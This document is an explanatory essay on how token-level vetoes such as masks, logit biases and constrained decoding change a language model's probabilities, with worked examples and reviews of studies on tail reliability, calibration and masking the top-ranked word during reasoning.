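# Do vetoes on likely outputs push language models into unreliable low-probability regions?

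## What does a veto do to a language model's probabilities?

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The software around it picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Chatbots and coding assistants produce all their answers this way. Their operators often want to rule out some outputs, such as insults, working instructions for a weapon, or a chatty opening line where another program expects pure data. A veto is any intervention that removes or sharply lowers the probability of an output the model would otherwise be likely to produce.

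When a veto blocks a likely output, the replacement has to come from continuations to which the model gave less probability, and training data usually contain fewer examples of those. The worry is that vetoes therefore push models into regions they have learned badly, where the text becomes less coherent, less accurate or less well matched to the model's confidence. Part of this worry has to be tested by experiment, but arithmetic alone rules out one version of it, in which blocking one word scrambles the relative probabilities of the others.

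### From text to a chosen token

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model's vocabulary holds many thousands of them. Each new token depends on the prefix, which is the prompt plus all the tokens generated so far. In current reasoning models, the prefix includes text that users never see. OpenAI explains in its guide to these models that they generate hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer, and that those tokens take up room in the model's working context.

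For each prefix, the model produces a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken from the distribution at that step. Most distributions have a head, the few tokens that have most of the probability, and a tail, the many tokens that each have very little.

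The network's raw result is a list of scores called logits, one per token. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y))

Here z(x) is the logit of token x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Decoding is the step that chooses a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature adjusts the draw by dividing every logit by a number T before softmax. Values of T above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prompt describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection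 and dispersion of something. At temperature 1, the model gives "light" 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4%, and more than half of the probability goes to tokens that previously shared 0.4%.

Plain sampling occasionally picks a token from the tail, so most software cuts off some of the tail before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token that has at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. The usual reason for these cuts, repeated in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), is that low probability tends to coincide with a lack of knowledge in the model. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) proves that a high enough threshold discards every truly impossible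 token if the model's errors stay within a known bound.

Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p as an improvement on the older rules. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the data and found no advantage in quality or diversity. Min-p still matters for studying vetoes because its threshold depends on the probability of the most likely token left after the veto.

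### Ways to impose a veto

The strictest veto is a mask, which sets a forbidden token's probability to exactly zero by adding minus infinity to its logit before softmax. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) uses masking as a stress test. Whenever the model's top-ranked token would start a new word, the software masks it and takes the next-ranked token.

A logit bias is a softer version of a veto. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents a programming interface that accepts a bias between −100 and 100 for any token. A value near −100 should amount to a ban, while a bias of −1 would lower a token's probability from 70% to about 46%. The interface also offers two penalties against repetition. A presence penalty applies to tokens that have already appeared, and a frequency penalty grows with the number of times they have appeared.

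Developers can also ask for output in a fixed format, defined by a formal grammar or by a schema for JSON (a common format for exchanging data between programs). Constrained decoding enforces the format by masking, at each step, every token that would break it. This can forbid nearly all tokens, whereas a mask in ordinary prose forbids only a handful.

Backtracking removes a forbidden phrase after the model has generated it. A program checks the output for the phrase and, when it appears, deletes the text back to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of the token that opened it, and resumes generation from there. This suits phrases better than masking does, because masking any one word of a phrase would forbid that word everywhere else too.

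An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not mention the price", changes the prefix. This may shift all the logits, but none has to fall to minus infinity, and the model may not comply. Kamijo and colleagues point out that when a model does badly under such a ban, the score doesn't show whether it is poor at following rules or unable to manage without the word. A mask removes the first possibility because it enforces the ban directly.

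Training changes the model's weights so that an output becomes unlikely after many different prefixes. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is a familiar example. There is no simple formula for where the lost probability goes, because the same weights also determine the probability of every other output.

Outside users cannot apply all of these to every model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature, top-p and top-k among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. OpenAI warns that support for its parameters varies, particularly among newer reasoning models. Partly for this reason, the cleanest experiments on masks will probably come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

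### Renormalisation and its cost

Let p(x) be the model's probability for token x, and let A be the set of tokens that a mask allows. The retained mass, α, is the total of p(x) over all tokens in A. With the forbidden tokens at zero, the remaining probabilities add up only to α, so softmax scales them up until they sum to one again:

q(x) = p(x) / α for x in A, and q(x) = 0 for every other token

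This scaling is called renormalisation. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained decoding with the same formula and calls α the "feasible mass".

The formula divides every allowed token's probability by the same number, so the ratios between these probabilities do not change. If one allowed token was three times as probable as another before the mask, it is still three times as probable afterwards. The mask therefore neither adds errors to the model's ranking of the allowed tokens nor corrects existing ones.

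Setting the logits of vetoed tokens to minus infinity gives the same distribution as renormalising over the allowed tokens, because softmax renormalises anyway. Lee (2025), in *(G)I-DLE*, mistakenly argues that the first method distorts the allowed tokens' probabilities and proposes the second instead. When the allowed tokens have a small total probability, renormalising widens the absolute gaps between them, which may explain the impression of distortion. Lee compared the two methods on 90 open-ended Korean questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, blocking Chinese, Japanese and Russian characters in four sizes of Qwen2.5. The proposed method scored slightly higher at three sizes and tied at the fourth. Since both methods define the same distribution, that gap must come from chance or a difference in the code. Plain masking also scored slightly higher than unmasked generation at every size, so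 the results give no sign that this mask made the answers worse.

A standard measure of how far the mask has moved the distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)), taken over tokens as q would draw them. For a mask, q(x)/p(x) equals 1/α for every allowed token, so there is nothing left to average:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) = log(1/α)

The negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a mask retains measures the mask's effect in bits. It is 1 bit for a mask that retains half of the probability, 3.3 bits for a tenth, and 6.6 bits for a hundredth.

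Reddy and colleagues add that no other distribution confined to the allowed tokens is closer to the original by this measure. For any distribution r on those tokens, KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + log(1/α), and KL(r‖q) is zero only when r and q are the same. Renormalising is therefore the way to apply a mask at a single step that changes the distribution least. Over a whole output, the expected divergences of the steps add up. Masking token by token can also drift away from true conditioning, which keeps the model's own relative probabilities among all complete outputs that satisfy the constraint. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that the two stay close when the allowed tokens have nearly equal chances of leading to an acceptable ending.

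### A worked example

Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.70, the next 0.15 and a third 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over several thousand others. Masking the top token leaves 0.30 of the original probability, so the KL divergence of the masked distribution from the original is log₂(1/0.30), or about 1.7 bits. The table shows how the mask and then two truncation rules change the probabilities.

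| | Original | After the mask | Mask, then top-p at 0.9 | Mask, then min-p at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Runner-up | 15% | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| Third token | 5% | 17% | 19% | 25% |
| Whole tail | 10% | 33% | 26% | 0% |

Under plain sampling, the veto raises the chance of drawing a tail token from one in ten to one in three. The worry is therefore real, but whether any tail token appears in the output depends on the decoding rule.

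Greedy decoding picks the runner-up, which the model originally gave a probability of 15%, regardless of how much the tail grows. Kamijo and colleagues decode greedily, so they use "injected surprisal" instead of α. This is the log ratio of the blocked token's original probability to the replacement's, which here is log₂(0.70/0.15), or about 2.2 bits.

Top-p behaves worse. Before the mask, top-p at 0.9 would have kept only the three leading tokens. After the mask, the two remaining leaders hold only 67%, so top-p adds tail tokens to reach 90%, and about 26% of draws go to them. Min-p at 0.1 sets its threshold at a tenth of the runner-up's new 50%, which is 5%. The third token is well above that. A tail token that originally had as much as 1% would now have only 3.3%, so the tail is excluded again.

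These figures assume that the mask comes first. If top-p comes first, it keeps the three most likely tokens, the mask removes one of them, and nothing from the tail gets in. This order can fail when the model is confident. In the rainbow sentence, top-p at 0.9 keeps only "light", so a mask on "light" would leave no token to choose. The point at which temperature is applied matters too. Schaeffer and colleagues report that min-p's inventors applied temperature after truncation in one human evaluation and before truncation in the next. For the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, min-p at 0.1 keeps both "light" and "sunlight" if temperature comes first, but only "light" if truncation does. Two experiments with the same listed settings can therefore expose a model to quite different amounts of its tail.

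### Three claims inside one worry

The worry about vetoes combines three claims: that the veto removes much of the probability, that the model has modelled the remaining outputs poorly, and that the damage persists in the text that follows. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

Retained mass shows how much probability a veto removes, and it varies enormously. Nguyen and colleagues give a second distribution, for a story that breaks off at "The battle that ensued". The model puts 70.3% on "was", so a mask on "was" retains about 30%. A mask on "light" in the rainbow sentence retains under 2%, a surprisal of nearly six bits. Reddy and colleagues describe a prompt that calls for JSON, where the model puts most of its probability on conversational openings such as "Ok". The grammar requires an opening brace, so the retained mass is close to zero.

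The candidates left after a mask can still be good when the retained mass is low. After the mask on "was", the leading candidates are "lasted" at 32%, "between" at 21% and "left" at 15%, and any of them can continue the story. In the rainbow sentence, where the retained mass is much lower, roughly three quarters of it goes to "sunlight", which is a good answer. But "water" also rises from 0.1% to about 6%, and it would make the sentence false. Log(1/α) does not distinguish good candidates from bad ones. Finding out whether a model's small probabilities can be trusted requires checking them against real text or correct answers.

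A veto's effect may persist because the replacement token joins the prefix, and every later distribution depends on the prefix. The replacement might have little effect on later tokens, or one odd word might make the next one odder. The JSON case isolates this possibility fairly well. Where the grammar allows only one token, decoding cannot choose a wrong one, so any harm must come from the prefix. Reddy and colleagues argue that such harm does occur, and that a run of improbable formatting tokens can shift the model's probabilities by the time it reaches the slot for the answer.

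"Damage" also has several meanings, because a veto can harm coherence, factuality or calibration without harming the other two. A text is coherent if it is grammatical and its parts fit together, and factual if its claims are true. In a sentence about rainbows, "the dispersion of water" is coherent but wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be correct. A loss of factuality may not change a fluency score at all, and a loss of calibration may not change an accuracy score.

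### Vetoes on wording and vetoes on content

A veto can block a particular wording or the content itself. Banning "was" blocks only a wording, and English has plenty of other ways to express the same meaning, so the result may be a slightly clumsier sentence. If the veto blocks the correct answer, even a model with flawless probabilities has no truthful output left unless the allowed outputs include some way of declining.

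Kamijo and colleagues applied the same mask to prose, where the model could use synonyms, and to Python code, where it often could not because keywords such as "return" and "def" have none. Every model they tested scored zero or almost zero on a standard set of programming problems. On multiple-choice questions, the mask could block the letter the model needed to give as its answer. They included that benchmark to show the limits of the method, and a low score on it is poor evidence that the model's low-probability choices are unreliable.

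Vetoes on content also upset calibration, for a reason unrelated to the tail. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives the right answer, A, a probability of 90%, and gives B 6%, C 3% and D 1%. Masking A and dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.10 raises B to 60%. That may be a reasonable probability that B is the best answer if A is excluded, but it is ten times the model's original estimate that B is correct. Anyone who reads the renormalised probabilities as confidence will therefore find the model badly overconfident.

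A person imposing a veto can misjudge whether it blocks only a wording or the content itself, because masks act on tokens. Most words have several token spellings, which vary with capitalization, a leading space, and whether the word is split into fragments. A developer who masks one token to keep a name out of a conversation may block only one spelling of it. Masking a common fragment may disable dozens of unrelated words.

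## How accurate are the probabilities of the outputs a veto leaves?

Renormalisation keeps the ratios between the allowed tokens, so a nonsensical token that outranked a sensible one before a veto still outranks it afterwards. The harm therefore depends on how well the model's smaller probabilities separate good continuations from bad ones, and on whether anyone treats the scaled-up probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence.

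### The unreliable tail

Distrust of the low-probability tail goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) gave the model the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When they sampled from the full distribution, the continuation soon became gibberish about talking cattle. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together receive too much probability.

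Small errors of this kind add up over a passage. If the tail has only 2% of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens contains about four tail tokens on average, and fewer than one passage in fifty contains none.

Holtzman and colleagues analysed 5,000 generated passages of up to 200 tokens. Plain sampling produced text with higher perplexity than human writing, which they took as a sign that unlikely tokens had entered the prefix and made it hard for the model to recover. Searching for the most probable text instead produced endless repetition. They proposed nucleus sampling, which most software now calls top-p. They also noticed that a fixed top-k cutoff sometimes lets in unsuitable tokens, and that renormalisation then makes those tokens more likely.

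But perplexity is weak evidence of quality, because it measures how predictable a text is to a model, and a predictable text can be wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a version of this for one class of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. If such a model is confident on one input, it can get other inputs wrong with no visible effect on perplexity.

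### Why a cutoff helps, and where it fails

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* explains why discarding low-probability tokens works. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the model never underestimates the log-probability of a token by more than δ. Every token then has at least e^(−δ) times its true probability.
2. Probabilities sum to one. Since all the other tokens keep at least that fraction of their true share, there is little room for any one token to have too much. The excess is at most 1 − e^(−δ).
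3. A token that could never occur in real text therefore has at most 1 − e^(−δ) in the model.
4. A cutoff at that value discards every such token.

For example, if δ is 0.05, the cutoff is about 4.9%. Nobody knows the right δ for a real model, so the proof is more useful for explaining why cutoffs work than for choosing one.

The guarantee applies to the model's original probabilities, but a veto rescales the probabilities of the tokens it leaves. Suppose a mask retains 30% of the probability. A token that had 2% before the mask has 6.7% after it, so it passes a 4.9% cutoff that would have excluded it. To keep the guarantee, the software has to apply the cutoff before the mask or divide the cutoff by the retained probability, which here raises it to about 16%.

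A cutoff also discards good tokens. If the model gives a bad token more probability than a good one, any cutoff that keeps the good one also keeps the bad one.

### The softmax bottleneck

One source of such errors is the softmax bottleneck. A model computes all its logits from a hidden state, a list of numbers summarising the prefix. The list typically has a few thousand numbers at most, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in this shorter list, so the logits cannot all vary independently. In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of one number, every distribution the model can produce lies on a single curve, so the model can only approximate a true distribution that lies off the curve.

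The same limit holds across prefixes. The true log-probabilities form a table with a row for every token and a column for every prefix. The model can reproduce this table exactly only if its rank is at most d + 1, which means that about d independent patterns are enough to build it. If the table for real language has a higher rank, the model must get some cells wrong. Training puts the most weight on tokens that occur often, so the errors will probably fall mostly on rare ones.

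*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* uses this structure to improve on cutoffs. Its algorithm uses the model's final weight matrix to identify which errors the bottleneck could have caused. Assuming that training has found the best available fit, the algorithm can sometimes prove that a low-probability token is possible, and keep it while rejecting a more probable one. In pilot tests, the method beat ordinary cutoffs when the settings were close to greedy decoding.

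The bottleneck need not affect the probability of a model's top token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a hidden state of two numbers is enough to give the top token its correct probability, to any precision, however large the vocabulary. A veto on the top token removes the only token this result covers.

Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does more harm during training. Training adjusts a model's weights by sending an error signal back from the logits through the same narrow layer. In five model families, from GPT-2 to Qwen 3, the layer removed between 95% and 99% of the signal's size, and some of what got through had turned into noise spread over the tail. They also trained eight models of about two billion parameters with output layers of different widths. The model with the widest layer needed a sixteenth of the training to reach the final error of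 the model with the narrowest. This is good evidence that the bottleneck slows learning, but they did not measure how accurate the tail was after training.

It is less clear how much of the error in finished models comes from the bottleneck. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice, and a direct comparison with training data suggests that other causes matter more.

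### Comparing the model with its training data

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) studies the Pythia models, whose training text is public. For each of about 84,000 prefixes, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with how often each token followed the prefix in that text. It measures the difference by total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. On 20% of the prefixes, this distance was at most 0.0056, a nearly perfect match.

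These matches are less reassuring about vetoes than they seem. Most of the best-fitted prefixes come from templates and standard blocks of code, where only one continuation occurs. One appears more than seven million times. If a veto blocks the expected token there, the model has to choose among tokens that may never have followed that prefix in training. Because those tokens together hold almost no probability, the distance would be close to zero however badly the model ranked them.

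The fit was poor for many frequent prefixes that have many possible continuations. Among prefixes that occurred at least 10,000 times, the rank correlation between the variety of continuations and the model's error was 0.81 in the largest model, Pythia-12B. For example, a fragment of Java code that ends just before a variable name occurs 14,151 times, but the model's distribution was flatter than the observed one and 0.79 away from it. Some flatness is sensible, since a programmer may choose a name that is absent from the data, but a distance of 0.79 is very large, and a veto leaves the most alternatives after prefixes like this one. The error was smaller after longer prefixes, which is encouraging for vetoes that act well into a text.

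Izzo also tested whether the bottleneck could explain the gap. He fitted a table of logits, with the same rank limit as the 2.8-billion-parameter model, directly to the 84,000 distributions. The table came much closer to the data than any of the trained models. So the bottleneck alone doesn't force errors of this size, at least on a sample far smaller than the full training text. Pythia models are small by current standards, and Izzo notes that a mistake in initialising the two largest may have hurt their training.

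### Valid tokens far down the ranking

Frequencies in training data cannot show whether an unusual token is a good choice. The most detailed test of this question is in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which calls a token valid if at least one acceptable output begins with the prefix plus that token. A distribution has order calibration if every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one, and shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid outputs it can lead to. Both are separate from calibration in the usual sense, where confidence matches accuracy.

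To judge a token, they forced the model to use it, completed the text by greedy decoding, and had a language model score the result from 1 to 10 on grammar, meaning and overall quality. The examples below come from Qwen3.5-35B writing a short story that began with "In". The judge was a compressed version of the same model.

| Rank of forced token | Token | Opening of the story | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
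| 1 | 2045 | "In 2045, the last library…" | 10 |
| 201 | Obsidian | "In Obsidian City…" | 10 |
| 208 | eeded | "Ineeded to write a story…" | 7 |
| 507 | ebriated | "Inebriated by the scent of rain…" | 10 |
| 10,002 | Eco-Station | "In Eco-Station 42…" | 10 |
| 23,606 | gone | "In gone, the clock struck thirteen…" | 7 |
| 42,273 | cartoons | "In cartoons, the sky is always blue…" | 10 |

Good and bad tokens are mixed throughout the probability ranking. "Cartoons" begins a good story from rank 42,273, while "eeded" produces a misspelling from rank 208. A token's probability alone therefore doesn't determine whether it is valid.

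Part of the reason is that probability measures more than quality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) points out that it also depends on how likely anyone is to express a given message. GPT-2 tends to assign higher probability to sentences about one moon than to sentences about several, because people on Earth mostly talk about one. A story set in Eco-Station 42 is also improbable because people rarely write about that setting.

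Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure the mixing with precision, the share of tokens above a cutoff that are valid, and recall, the share of valid continuations that remain reachable. As they moved the cutoff down to rank 80,000, precision fell sharply near the top while recall rose slowly. They then repeated the test over three consecutive steps, for ten combinations of prompt and prefix, and the best trade-off between precision and recall worsened at each step. The later steps followed tokens from as far down as rank 1,000, so choosing a low-ranked token may make the next ranking less reliable, but the experiment did not separate this from the effect of depth itself.

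The judge's mistakes probably make valid and invalid tokens look more mixed than they are. It agreed with human labels on 80.9% of 100 texts, and mislabelling a fifth of the tokens would make even a perfect ranking look disordered. Tasks with known answers avoid this problem. In one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, and it ranked every valid token above every invalid one. In another, models had to produce random numbers subject to a limit on their sum, and valid and invalid tokens overlapped again. The ranking seems to separate valid from invalid tokens when the answers form a short, familiar list, but not when an answer has to satisfy a condition that spans several tokens.

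### How the losses compound

Small losses at each step can become large over a whole output. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for any rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens and discards the rest. They measure the loss of precision or recall at a step by its negative logarithm, and define a hard step as one where holding the precision loss to η or less costs at least ρ in recall. If an output has m hard steps and must be valid with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the permitted failure rate), then

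recall ≤ exp(−ρ · (m − log(1/(1−δ))/η))

whenever the expression in the outer brackets is positive. Suppose that an output has 100 hard steps, that η is 0.01 and ρ is 0.1, and that 90% of outputs must be valid. The precision losses can then total at most 0.105, so no more than ten steps can exceed 0.01. The other 90 or so each lose nearly a tenth of the valid continuations. Only about one valid output in 7,700 can remain reachable.

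A strict cutoff therefore protects validity but reduces variety. After a veto, it may discard most of the good replacements along with the bad ones. A loose cutoff preserves variety but lets in more invalid tokens, and the risk accumulates with each step. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of a valid token, the whole output has only a 36% chance of being valid. The theorem assumes that the decoder picks evenly among the tokens it keeps. Real decoders favour the likelier ones, so they choose invalid tokens less often than you would expect from simply counting tokens.

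Across nine model sizes from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the overall trade-off between precision and recall improved slightly with size, but recall at 80% precision stayed low and followed no steady trend. Each estimate averages only three prompts and positions, so small differences between models mean little.

The other failure, of shape, gives good alternatives probabilities that are too low. When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 nearly always gave one of a handful, most often Valparaíso in Chile. All other real cities would be equally valid answers, so their low probabilities reflect only the model's habit. Banning "Valparaíso" would not reduce accuracy as long as the decoder then picked another city. Raising the temperature is a poor way to reach such alternatives, because much of the freed probability goes to the many invalid tokens in the tail.

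### When the right answer is improbable

A token that is valid in a story may not be correct in an answer. Researchers have separately studied whether models do worse on tasks with one right answer when that answer is unlikely text.

The standard test is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) explains such gaps with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer depends both on how well it fits the coded text and on how likely it was beforehand. If a model has learned the cipher badly, the fit is uncertain, so the answer depends mostly on prior likelihood.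 GPT-4 sometimes replaced the message with a familiar saying, such as "We are what we repeatedly do."

Reasoning step by step did not remove the effect. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that accuracy was still substantially higher for the most probable messages than for the least probable. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was no narrower than GPT-4's. The model was also more accurate on probable answers when it had to decode Pig Latin, swap words or reverse a list. In all four tasks, it tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers.

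The preview dates from September 2024, and models have improved a lot since. Current models may decode these ciphers almost perfectly, and the test then couldn't show whether the effect remains. McCoy and colleagues had this problem with o1, which scored about equally well on common and rare versions of several tasks. A difference appeared only when they made the tasks harder.

None of these experiments includes a veto, but they suggest that one could either help or hurt accuracy. It could help by blocking a familiar but wrong answer that the model would otherwise give. But if it leaves the right answer available only in improbable wording, the model has to answer under the conditions where its accuracy was lowest.

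### Confidence after a veto

As the earlier four-option example showed, masking the most likely answer raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Banning A leaves a total probability of 0.4, and renormalizing raises B to 0.75. Whether 0.75 is the right confidence in B depends on why A was banned.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions with these probabilities, A is right on 600, B on 300 and C on 100. The table compares three reasons for the ban.

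| When A is banned | Questions affected | B is right on | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when A is false | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Always, for an unrelated reason | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| By a checker that catches 80% of false A's and wrongly bans 20% of true ones | 440 | 240 | 55% |

The renormalised figure is correct only in the first case, where the ban amounts to proof that A is false. If A is banned because it contains a competitor's name, say, the ban carries no information about the question, and B is still right 30% of the time. A fallible fact-checker falls somewhere in between. (The third row assumes that the checker does equally well whether B or C is the right answer.)

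When a ban has no bearing on the truth, multiplying the new probability by the retained mass recovers the original probability (0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3). The operator only needs to have saved the probabilities from before the mask. With an imperfect checker, the correct probability also depends on the checker's error rates.

All this assumes the model was calibrated to begin with, and many are not. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, tested five reasoning models and two instruction-tuned models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They let each model reason, added the words "So, the answer is", and divided the probability of each option by the total for all the options. They calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.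 It ranged from 0.19 to 0.42, and every model was overconfident. Nemotron, the worst, answered 51% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of roughly 92%.

Dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options is the same calculation as masking every other token. If a model was about to write that the information was insufficient, the calculation removes that probability and scales up the options' probabilities to total 1. This could inflate confidence, but Ozaki and colleagues did not compare the figures with and without the restriction. They also did not test the same models before post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. They cite earlier work that identifies instruction tuning and training on human preferences as main causes of overconfidence, but their own results cannot show how much comes from those causes and how much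 from the restricted answer set.

### Banning words that raise confidence

Ozaki and colleagues also tried to make models less confident by banning certain words from their reasoning. They used regression to find words and short phrases that tended to appear before confident answers. For one model, the list included "looking", "yes", "option" and "answer wait let". They then prompted each model to avoid the five strongest predictors and, in a separate test, to use them.

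| Model | Calibration error: normal / banned / encouraged | Accuracy: normal / banned / encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 / 0.318 / 0.312 | 63% / 63% / 62% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 / 0.166 / 0.167 | 76% / 83% / 82% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 / 0.334 / 0.409 | 51% / 55% / 50% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 / 0.194 / 0.209 | 80% / 73% / 71% |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 / 0.191 / 0.197 | 78% / 80% / 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 / 0.205 / 0.245 | 27% / 50% / 30% |
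| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 / 0.128 / 0.132 | 66% / 65% / 25% |

The ban lowered the calibration error in six of the seven models, and encouraging the same words lowered it in five. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the words themselves cause overconfidence, but if the words were the main cause, the two instructions should have had opposite effects. Changing the prompt may explain much of the reduction in both cases.

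Some of the largest improvements look less impressive on other measures. Qwen2.5 began at 27% accuracy on questions with four or five options, close to guessing, so the new prompt may have fixed some unrelated failure. In Phi-4 mini the calibration error more than halved, but the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the probabilities, got worse. Another test applied the banned phrases from three sets of questions to two others. Calibration error fell in all five models tested, but the two with the largest falls also became much worse at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

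A mask is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the prompt. When Ozaki and colleagues masked the listed phrases, calibration did not improve consistently, and accuracy sometimes dropped a lot, most of all in Qwen2.5. This may be because it is hard to reason about a multiple-choice question without words like "option". Subtracting between 1 and 5 from the phrases' logits worked better, lowering calibration error in several models and mostly preserving accuracy. Even a penalty of 5 only divides a token's odds by about 150, so a model can still use the word when nothing else fits.

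## What happens when the most likely next word is blocked?

In two experiments from August 2026, researchers blocked a language model's most likely next token. In the first, most of the smaller models failed arithmetic problems that they could otherwise solve. In the second, readers found the altered text more creative and seldom thought it worse. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two methods intervene at different moments and the researchers tested them on different tasks.

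### Masking the top choice at every word

Decoding-Level Taboo, a stress test by Kamijo and colleagues, intervenes whenever the model's top-ranked token would start a new word. It blocks the top i candidates, where i is the test's main setting, and selects the highest-ranked remaining token. It changes nothing in the middle of a word.

After a model has used its second-choice word, the same ban applies to the next word, which is much harsher than forcing one word and letting the model recover. The ban also has gaps. The software recognises the start of a word by a marker in the token, usually one that stands for a leading space, so it can miss numerals and words attached to punctuation. Some of the numbers in an arithmetic solution may therefore escape the ban. A model can also sometimes rebuild a blocked word from smaller fragments.

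The strength of each intervention is its injected surprisal, the log ratio of the top token's original probability to the replacement's.

The main outcome is conditional retention, the share of a model's normally correct answers that remain correct under the mask. If a model normally solves 400 problems and still solves 200 of them under the mask, its retention is 50%. Problems it normally gets wrong don't count.

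The most useful results come from GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school maths problems. The models wrote out their reasoning using greedy decoding. The table gives conditional retention for models of similar size.

| Model | Base, i = 1 | Instruction-tuned, i = 1 | Instruction-tuned, i = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
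| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

Retention was mostly higher in larger models. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, retention at i = 1 rose from 6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 93% at 32 billion, then fell to 85% at 72 billion. The 32-billion model still had 74% retention when the software blocked its top eight candidates. Retention was lower and more erratic in the base models, at 59% for 32 billion parameters and 39% for 72 billion. These larger models each answered only 100 problems, so small differences between them mean little.

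Even models with low retention often reroute successfully. If a solution contains 100 forced words, each with the same independent chance of ruining the answer, a retention of 48% means that chance is 0.7% per word. For the base Qwen2.5-7B, with 8% retention, it is 2.5%, and for the tuned 32-billion-parameter model it is under 0.1%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how a small risk per word can become a large loss when a test intervenes at nearly every word.

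In three of the four model families, the instruction-tuned versions kept much more of their accuracy than the base versions, even though the mask pushed them further down their own rankings because they were more confident in their top choices. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to rebuild a line of reasoning when their preferred words are unavailable, but they did not test which part of the training is responsible. The gap also appeared when they sampled at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Llama was the exception at 8 billion parameters, but at 70 billion its tuned version kept 75% of its normal accuracy, compared with 36% for the base version.

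Kamijo and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 64 problems that it solved normally but not at i = 1. The model rarely made just a single arithmetic mistake. More often, it never reached an answer. On a problem that required the average of 30 and 20 minutes, the masked model kept halving 60 and 30. In another, it wrote 216 as 200 + 16, then as 200 + 10 + 6, and went on splitting the number until it reached the 512-token limit. Doubling the limit did not help this model. These loops are the kind of persistent damage we would expect if vetoes push models into unreliable regions.

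### When the blocked word has no substitute

The other Taboo results depend heavily on whether the model had another acceptable token. The extreme case is HumanEval, a set of Python problems, where scores fell almost to zero because of the lack of synonyms. Only one model kept a solution in any condition, and it kept one out of 102.

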